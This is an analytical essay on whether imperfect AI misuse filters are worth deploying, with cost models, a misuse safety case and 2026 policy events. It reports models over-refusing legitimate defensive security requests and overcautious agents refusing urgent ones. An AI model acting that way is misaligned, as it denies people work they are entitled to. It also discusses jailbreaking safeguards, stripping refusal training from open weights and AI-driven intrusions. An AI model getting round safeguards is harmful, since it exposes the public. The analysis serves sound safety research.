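The developer of an open-weight model could widen the gap by leaving dangerous material out of the model's training data. If this lowered the model's chance of success in the earlier example from 10 to 9 percent, the attacker's cost would rise from $60 to about $67. That is a small gain, but the same effort spent on the strongest hosted model's filter would achieve nothing. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the attacker can switch to another open-weight model whose developer took no such step, and anyone with the weights can train the model further. AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests.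 Putting back missing knowledge is probably harder, since it requires good training material.

### What attackers used in late 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published direct evidence about attackers' choices in November 2026. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) warned about attacks using software that lets AI agents carry out much of an intrusion. Its developers had meant it for testing an organisation's own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC had seen such attacks increase since September in several sectors. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which a program sends requests to a hosted model.)

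Those are two of the three alternatives in the example. The NCSC did not say how many of these attackers had first tried an official account, so filters may not have driven them away. They may have started with the cheaper option to save money. Either way, a stricter filter at a leading company would not have applied to those using open-weight models.

The NCSC also found that these agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and learned immediately from failure, but did not exploit any new kinds of weakness. They were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

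### The case for resilience

If attackers can go round a filter, the defender can still try to reduce the harm they do. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this should be the main response. She was answering a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of powerful models and building safeguards into the models.

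Toner agrees with them about the danger. She objects that the cost of training the best model keeps rising while the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop in a couple of years. To keep a particular ability from terrorists, the authorities would therefore have to watch more people and smaller machines every year. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with enough land because of the traces in the soil. Such controls would be oppressive and ineffective.

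Toner proposes treating the lag between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, she suggests helping power and water operators improve their security, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing treatments that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as examples of the scale of effort she has in mind.

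Toner's argument depends on whether the preparations can be finished in time. Suppose a water company needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable equipment and starts when a hosted model first shows a dangerous ability. If an open-weight model matches that ability six months later, the company is exposed for a year. A forecast that gave it six months' more notice would cut that to six months, and persuading developers to delay the open release by three months would cut it to three. She supports both measures, but acknowledges that progress might be too fast, or the repairs too difficult, for her strategy to prevent a disaster. A new technique could also, without warning, make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

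AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months leaves little time for large engineering projects, but many useful repairs are smaller. The NCSC said that established good practice could prevent nearly every attack it had seen. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for far too long. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as adding that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

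The argument for basic security resembles the argument for shelters. Suppose 1,000 hacking attempts would succeed without further protection, half using hosted models and half using open-weight ones. A filter that blocks 99 percent of the hosted half leaves 505 successes. If half of the blocked attackers then switch to an open-weight model and succeed, the total rises to about 750. Security improvements that stop 60 percent of all attempts are much less reliable than the filter, but on their own they leave 400 successes, and combining them with the filter leaves about 300.

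The weakness in this case is that people have to carry out the improvements. An AI company can update one filter and cover all its users, but thousands of organisations must each fix their own systems, and many have ignored the advice for years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and calls for urgent investment. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet reliable enough.

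### Harms that are hard to absorb

The reply to Toner is strongest for engineered pathogens, because deaths cannot be reversed and one infected person can infect others before anyone knows an attack has taken place. After a cyberattack, by contrast, a company can restore its files from a backup, and a software supplier can send out a patch overnight.

If the number of infections doubles every four days, delaying the response by 30 days lets the outbreak grow about 180-fold. Vaccines usually take much longer than a month to develop, produce and distribute. Early warning is therefore valuable, since detecting the outbreak a week sooner would make it about 70 percent smaller when the response begins. But some people would already be ill by the time it was detected, and a pathogen that spread faster would leave less time to respond.

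This makes prevention more important in biology than in hacking, though a filter may not achieve it. If an open-weight model can give the same help, a determined attacker can use that instead. AISI warned that its results for hacking can't be applied to other subjects, so the gap in biology may be shorter or longer than the 4 to 7 months it found. Toner thought that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had judged from tests that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help to create them.

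DNA screening avoids part of this problem, because a supplier that checks its orders can stop a dangerous one whether the customer used a filtered model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Attackers may try to go round screening too, by looking for a supplier that doesn't check. But an attacker who needs physical materials probably has fewer alternatives than one who needs only answers, and suppliers can't copy DNA as easily as a website can copy a model's weights.

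### Using filters to buy time

Filters and resilience depend on each other more than the dispute between Toner and her opponents suggests. The lag between hosted and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare only if attackers can't freely use the hosted models in the meantime. Without a filter, everyone could use a model's dangerous abilities on the day the company released it. Toner wants to keep some of this friction, and objects mainly to the idea that it could work indefinitely.

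An imperfect filter is better suited to this temporary job than to permanent prevention. Suppose attackers make 1,000 independent attempts a month, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. The chance of at least one success is about 45 percent over six months and more than 99 percent over five years. That delay is useful against hacking, because defenders can repair many systems in six months and recover from some failures. A 45 percent chance of failure would be far too high for a pathogen, so the filter would have to be much better even if it was needed only briefly.

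The months gained are worth little if the filter also keeps defenders from using the model, as happened to Hugging Face's investigators. If a developer gives vetted defenders fuller access, they can look for weaknesses with the strongest tools before attackers have anything comparable. Once defenders repair a weakness, attackers can't exploit it with any model, including those that appear after the filter has stopped making a difference.

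## When is an imperfect filter worth deploying?

An imperfect filter is worth deploying if it prevents more harm than it causes, counting the money spent on it and the legitimate work it interrupts. A fraud filter can easily meet that standard, but a filter against mass-casualty weapons can stop 99.99 percent of attempts and still leave a disaster almost certain, unless few people try or most of those who get past it fail for other reasons.

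### The decision rule

The net benefit of a filter over a year is

Σ *n*(*q* − *q*′)*H* − *R* − *FW*

The Σ sums the first term over every kind of misuser. For each kind, *n* is the number of people, *q* is the chance that one would succeed without the filter, *q*′ is the chance with it, and *H* is the harm a successful one does. *R* is the cost of running the filter, including the engineers and reviewers. *F* is the number of legitimate requests it wrongly refuses, and *W* is the average loss from a wrong refusal. A developer choosing between several filters should pick the one with the highest net benefit, or none if all the net benefits are negative.

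Each kind of misuser needs its own term because a filter can stop nearly everyone who gives up quickly and still be useless against people who persist, much as McNamara's light defence was suited to an attack from China but not one from the Soviet Union. *q*′ must also account for what blocked misusers do next. If they can all get the same help from an open-weight model, *q*′ equals *q* and the filter prevents nothing.

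All the terms have to be in the same units, which is awkward when the harm is measured in deaths and the downside of filtering is measured in lost working time.

### A thousand misusers

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and all of them would succeed if it had no filter. Of these, 900 can make 5 attempts, 90 can make 100, and 10 who have automated the work can make 10,000. If attempts are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the expected number who succeed at least once.

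| Misusers | Attempts each | Successful with a 99% filter | Successful with a 99.99% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5 | 44.1 | 0.45 |
| 90 | 100 | 57.1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 6.32 |
| All 1,000 | 113,500 in total | about 111 | about 8 |

The 99 percent filter stops 889 people and the 99.99 percent filter stops 992, but neither is likely to stop everyone. Even with the stricter filter, the chance that all 113,500 attempts fail is about 1 in 85,000.

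The two filters also differ in who gets past them. With the 99 percent filter, nine in ten of those who succeed have 100 attempts or fewer, while with the 99.99 percent filter, the ten most persistent people account for more than 80 percent of the successes. Bans therefore help much more when the filter is already good. If they kept everyone to 100 attempts, the number of successful misusers would fall from 111 to about 108 with the 99 percent filter, and from 8 to between 1 and 2 with the 99.99 percent filter.

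When harm is cumulative, the number of successes may matter more than the number of people who succeed, because a fraudster who gets through can carry on. The 99 percent filter would let through 1,135 of the 113,500 attempts, 1,000 of them from the ten persistent people, but it would still prevent 99 percent of the damage.

### Where the answer changes for cumulative harm

Suppose each successful misuser does $10,000 of damage in total, and each filter costs $1 million a year to run. The service handles a billion legitimate requests a year. The 99 percent filter wrongly refuses 0.05 percent of them, and the 99.99 percent filter wrongly refuses 0.5 percent. Each wrongful refusal costs $1 on average.

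| Yearly cost | No filter | 99% filter | 99.99% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage by misusers | $10 million | $1.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Running the filter | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Wrong refusals | $0 | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $10 million | $2.6 million | $6.1 million |

The leakier filter is the better choice here. The stricter one stops another 104 people but adds $4.5 million in wrong refusals, or about $43,000 for each extra person stopped. The stricter filter becomes the better choice if a successful misuser does more damage than that. If a successful misuser does less than about $1,700 of damage, it is better to have no filter.

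Both thresholds rise if blocked misusers can succeed with another model. If four in five would do so, the filter prevents only a fifth as much harm, and the thresholds rise to about $8,400 and $217,000. At $10,000 of damage per misuser, the 99 percent filter would then be only just worth deploying.

### Where the answer changes for single-success harm

Suppose the same 1,000 people want help with a mass-casualty weapon, and what matters is whether anyone carries out an attack. If everyone who got help went on to attack, neither filter would make any practical difference. But a weapon also takes materials, equipment and skill, so many of those people would fail. The table gives the chance of at least one attack for different probabilities that a person who gets help carries one out.

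| Chance that help leads to an attack | No filter | 99% filter | 99.99% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | almost 100% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 67% | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.08% |

When help rarely leads to an attack, the filter reduces the risk almost as much as it would reduce fraud. If help leads to an attack 1 time in 10,000, the 99 percent filter cuts the risk by about 89 percent, which is also the share of people it stops.

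The number of people trying matters too. Suppose only ten people want the weapon, nine of them make 5 attempts each and one makes 100, and anyone who gets help carries out an attack. The chance of an attack is 77 percent with the 99 percent filter and 1.4 percent with the 99.99 percent filter. One more person making 10,000 attempts would raise the second figure to 64 percent. A developer relying on a filter against this kind of harm therefore needs to know whether even one such person exists, or to prevent anyone from making 10,000 attempts.

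### When caution does more harm than good

Some wrong refusals cost far more than $1, such as those that hampered Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made while protecting live computer systems in a national competition. Three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2 percent of them. The rate was 43.8 percent for requests about making a system harder to break into, which is one of the most useful things a defender can do.

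The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that included a statement that the work was authorised, compared with 11.6 percent of those without one. Rewording the authorised requests to remove the statement lowered their refusal rate to 13.7 percent. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can still claim to be authorised as easily as a defender can.

Some safeguards make a model less useful without making it safer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested a prompt that primes the model to refuse. The prompt blocked nothing harmful, but the model left 39 of 100 harmless requests unanswered, compared with 8 with no added defence.

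Even a safeguard that blocks some attacks can do more harm than good. *SentryBench* (2026) tested AI agents for public-safety work, where ignoring a real emergency can be as harmful as falling for an attack. Making the agents more cautious changed the success rate of attacks by at most 3.7 percentage points, but the more cautious agents refused many urgent requests, in some cases all of them. Caution increased total harm for all three models tested.

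A developer can reduce these costs by applying the decision rule to each type of request instead of blocking a whole topic. Blocking a type of request is worthwhile if the malicious share multiplied by the harm per malicious request exceeds the legitimate share multiplied by the cost of each wrong refusal. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a wrong refusal costs $1, blocking is worthwhile only if each malicious request would do more than about $10,000 of harm. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly proposes judging a request by how much it would help attackers and defenders, because a rule based on topic alone treats both groups the same.

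### A safety case for misuse safeguards

A real developer doesn't know how many misusers it has or how persistent they are. It can estimate both and argue in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and elsewhere set one out for a hypothetical AI developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025).

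The developer wants to show that its model adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm. It considers misuse by novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Only a project of more than two weeks, not a single request, counts as an attempt to cause large-scale harm.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a project would involve, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent, giving partial credit for partly useful answers. To avoid slowing the test down, the developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, then adds a separate team's estimate of how long getting a new account would take. The red-teamers should be more skilled than the novices, earn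 bonuses for succeeding, and own no shares in the company.

The developer then feeds the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the AI model adds to the risk. The yearly risk is

*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The developer calculates this risk with the safeguarded model and again with no AI model, and the difference is the uplift. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without AI uses the curve for an unprotected model, evidently by mistake.)

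Safeguards lower the risk by making the same progress take longer. If a novice needs *r* answers and can use *Q* of them a day, the project takes *r*/*Q* days with an unprotected model and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with a protected one, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent getting past the safeguards.

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use two a day. With an unprotected model, the project takes 50 days. Getting past the safeguards adds 100 days. Novices start 25 such projects a year. One novice in five would keep going for 50 days, but only one in 25 would last for 150. Those who finish have a 10 percent chance of causing the harm, and the rest have none.

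| | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.02 (assumed) |
| Unprotected model | 25 × 20% × 10% = 0.5 |
| Safeguarded model | 25 × 4% × 10% = 0.1 |

The safeguarded model adds 0.08 successes a year. If each caused $1 billion of damage, the uplift would be $80 million a year, which the developer compares with its limit.

The estimate can become outdated after release, when many more people start looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore keeps the red team working while the model is in use, and lets it search the internet and black markets for other people's jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

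Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a month was short enough. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. They acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and that a case like theirs is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause harm.

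### How many people will try, and how hard?

The uplift model assumes that the number of attempts a year is fixed, so it will underestimate the risk if a powerful AI model encourages more people to try. Suppose attempts in the example double to 50 when the developer releases the safeguarded model. Expected successes rise to 0.2, and the uplift rises from 0.08 to 0.18, even though the safeguards are as hard to beat as before.

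*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) lets these numbers vary. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, calculating risk by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. In these models, AI increases the risk through all four factors, and none dominates. This is a reason to doubt that the number of attempts is fixed, although the evidence consists of estimates by experts and by AI systems imitating experts.

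Nine human experts also gave estimates for one of the models. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the chance of success. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but the number of people who might try has no fixed upper limit. Red-teaming can't settle this disagreement, because it measures how hard the safeguards are to beat, not how many people will try. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

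Persistence is just as hard to estimate. If one novice in 10, rather than one in 25, would last 150 days, the uplift would rise from 0.08 to 0.23. The few people willing to persist the longest matter most, and a survey of experts is least likely to be accurate about them.

The 100 days for getting past the safeguards may also be far too high. Davies of the AI Security Institute reported that, for some models, finding a way past the safeguards took up to seven hours. If a novice could buy or copy a universal jailbreak that took seven hours to find, and it kept working, the 50-day project would take barely longer than with an unprotected model. The safety case relies on the developer to prevent this by retraining its safeguards on known jailbreaks every 24 hours. If that forced the novice to find a new jailbreak every day, at seven hours each, it would add 350 hours, or about 44 eight-hour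 days. Quick repairs would then discourage the novice more than the difficulty of the first jailbreak would.

Another possible gap is that a novice with nearly $30,000 might be able to afford the search for a universal jailbreak. For the two most resistant models, FAR.AI could say only that finding one by random search would cost more than $14,200. The hypothetical developer plans for this by offering rewards for jailbreaks and by buying any on the black market that a novice could afford, which works only if the sellers offer them to the developer too.

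Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than having no model. That seems right if the developer uses it to find out which assumptions its decision depends on. A developer whose estimated risk would stay below its limit even with ten times as many attempts has a much stronger case for deployment than one whose estimate is barely below the limit.

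### Adding a filter or releasing a model

People often confuse adding a filter to a model already in use with releasing a more dangerous model because it has a filter. In the first case the alternative is the same model without a filter, while in the second it is not releasing the model.

Suppose each of the 1,000 misusers already has a 2 percent chance of succeeding by other means, so 20 would succeed if the developer did not release a new model.

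| Decision | Expected successful misusers |
|---|---|
| Keep the model unreleased | 20 |
| Release it without a filter | 1,000 |
| Release it with a 99% filter | about 129 |
| Release it with a 99.99% filter | about 28 |

If the model is already in use, adding the 99 percent filter stops 871 misusers, which is a strong argument for it. If the model is not yet in use, releasing it with that filter creates 109 successful misusers who would otherwise have failed. The developer can't count the 871 as a benefit of the release, because they would have failed without it too. It has to justify the 109 by the model's benefits to everyone else.

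*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a related distinction between two kinds of safety case. An inability case is an argument that the model can't cause the harm, while a control case is an argument that safeguards prevent people from using a dangerous ability. A failed filter does little damage if the inability case is sound. But if the developer released the model because of the filter, a failure exposes the public to the danger the filter was meant to contain. The uplift model suits this second situation because it compares the safeguarded model with having no AI model at all.

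### Anthropic's pause

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Amodei said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

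The pause on releases, which lasts until the classifiers improve, is separate from the training delay that made most of the headlines. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions).

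Because the pause applies to new models, it shows how the same classifiers can be worth keeping on a model already in use but too weak to justify releasing a stronger one.

A filter may also have to improve by a larger factor than the harm grows. Suppose a new model makes each success ten times as harmful, and the developer wants to keep the expected damage from the 1,000 misusers the same as it was with a 99 percent filter. The number who succeed has to fall from 111 to 11. A 99.9 percent filter lets through a tenth as many attempts, but it only reduces the number to 23, because the ten most persistent people still get through. To reach 11, the developer needs a filter that lets through about one attempt in 5,200, roughly a fiftieth as many as the 99 percent filter.

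OpenAI also tied the pace of its model development to its safeguards that year. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes stronger monitoring and security after early evidence that its Astra model might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

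Amodei calls Anthropic's delays costly, although *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on which safeguards developers choose and how they test them, and that a company can lead others to adopt better practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming, and objects that its race to stay ahead pushes competitors to race too. He is criticising Anthropic's whole strategy, so his objections don't count against the pause itself.

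### Deploying a partial filter and improving it

The best argument for deploying an imperfect filter on an existing model is that most misusers may not try very hard. In the example, a filter that blocked only 90 percent of attempts would stop 531 of the 900 people who give up after five attempts. Waiting for a better filter would let all 900 through in the meantime.

Deployment also helps the developer improve the filter. Ordinary use reveals false positives that tests miss, and real attackers try things that red-teamers didn't think of. If the filter turns out to do more harm than good, the developer can loosen it or turn it off.

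This argument is strong when harm adds up over many successful misuses, but much weaker when one success is enough to cause the harm. It also doesn't justify releasing a more dangerous model to find out where its filter fails.

### Withholding a model or restricting it to vetted users

A developer can avoid many of these leaks by not offering the dangerous ability to the public, because people can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. Offering the ability only to vetted users preserves some of its benefits and helps with the problem that Campbell and colleagues found. The developer can check a security team's identity and employer before giving it access, instead of guessing from the wording of each request whether the team is attacking or defending.

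Suppose general release would bring $1 billion a year in benefits, and $200 million of that would go to vetted users. With the 99.99 percent filter, general release adds 7.5 successful misusers. Vetted access adds 0.05 rather than zero because a misuser may occasionally pass the checks or steal an account. The table leaves out running costs and mistaken refusals.

| Damage per successful misuser | Best choice |
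|---|---|
| Under $107 million | General release |
| $107 million to $4 billion | Vetted users only |
| Over $4 billion | No release |

With the 99 percent filter, general release adds 109 successful misusers and stops being the best choice at about $7 million. A better filter therefore lets a developer reasonably offer a wider range of models to everyone, which is a good reason to hold a model back while improving the filter.

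Restricted access was tried on a large scale in June 2026. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could again offer its strongest cybersecurity model, Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The Commerce Department had effectively banned the model two weeks earlier.

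OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said it shouldn't become "the long-term default". One difficulty is deciding who qualifies. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that companies are confused about the "trusted partner" programme, which gives members early access to the most advanced models. Small organisations may find it hardest to join, even though many badly need better security.

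The strongest objection is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, made this point about Anthropic's Fable 5, which the company had taken offline to comply with a government order. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risks that weren't also present in other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, keeping Fable 5 offline deprived defenders of a useful tool and did little to hinder attackers. The objection is weaker when the restricted model can do things no public model can.

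### Spending the effort elsewhere

Money spent on a filter could instead go towards repairing vulnerable systems, preventing fraud or screening DNA orders. In the example with $10,000 of damage per misuser, upgrading from the 99 percent filter to the 99.99 percent one costs about $43,000 for each extra person stopped. If a bank can prevent the same fraud for $5,000 by checking suspicious payments, the money is better spent on those checks.

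Clymer and colleagues note that their uplift model can account for such measures. Good backups reduce the damage from a successful attack, and repairing software reduces the attacker's chance of success. Halving either the damage per success or the number of successful misusers added by the AI model would halve the uplift. A government could use the same calculation to compare a grant for water companies with a stricter rule for AI developers.

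A developer has less freedom to choose between a filter and other defences, because it controls its own filter but not other organisations' security. The case for spending elsewhere is therefore much stronger against an expensive final improvement than against a cheap basic filter. In the example, the 99 percent filter costs $1.5 million a year, including the cost of wrong refusals, and stops 889 people at about $1,700 each. It can be worth running even if other defences cost less per person stopped, because the developer can run it without taking money from anyone else's repairs.
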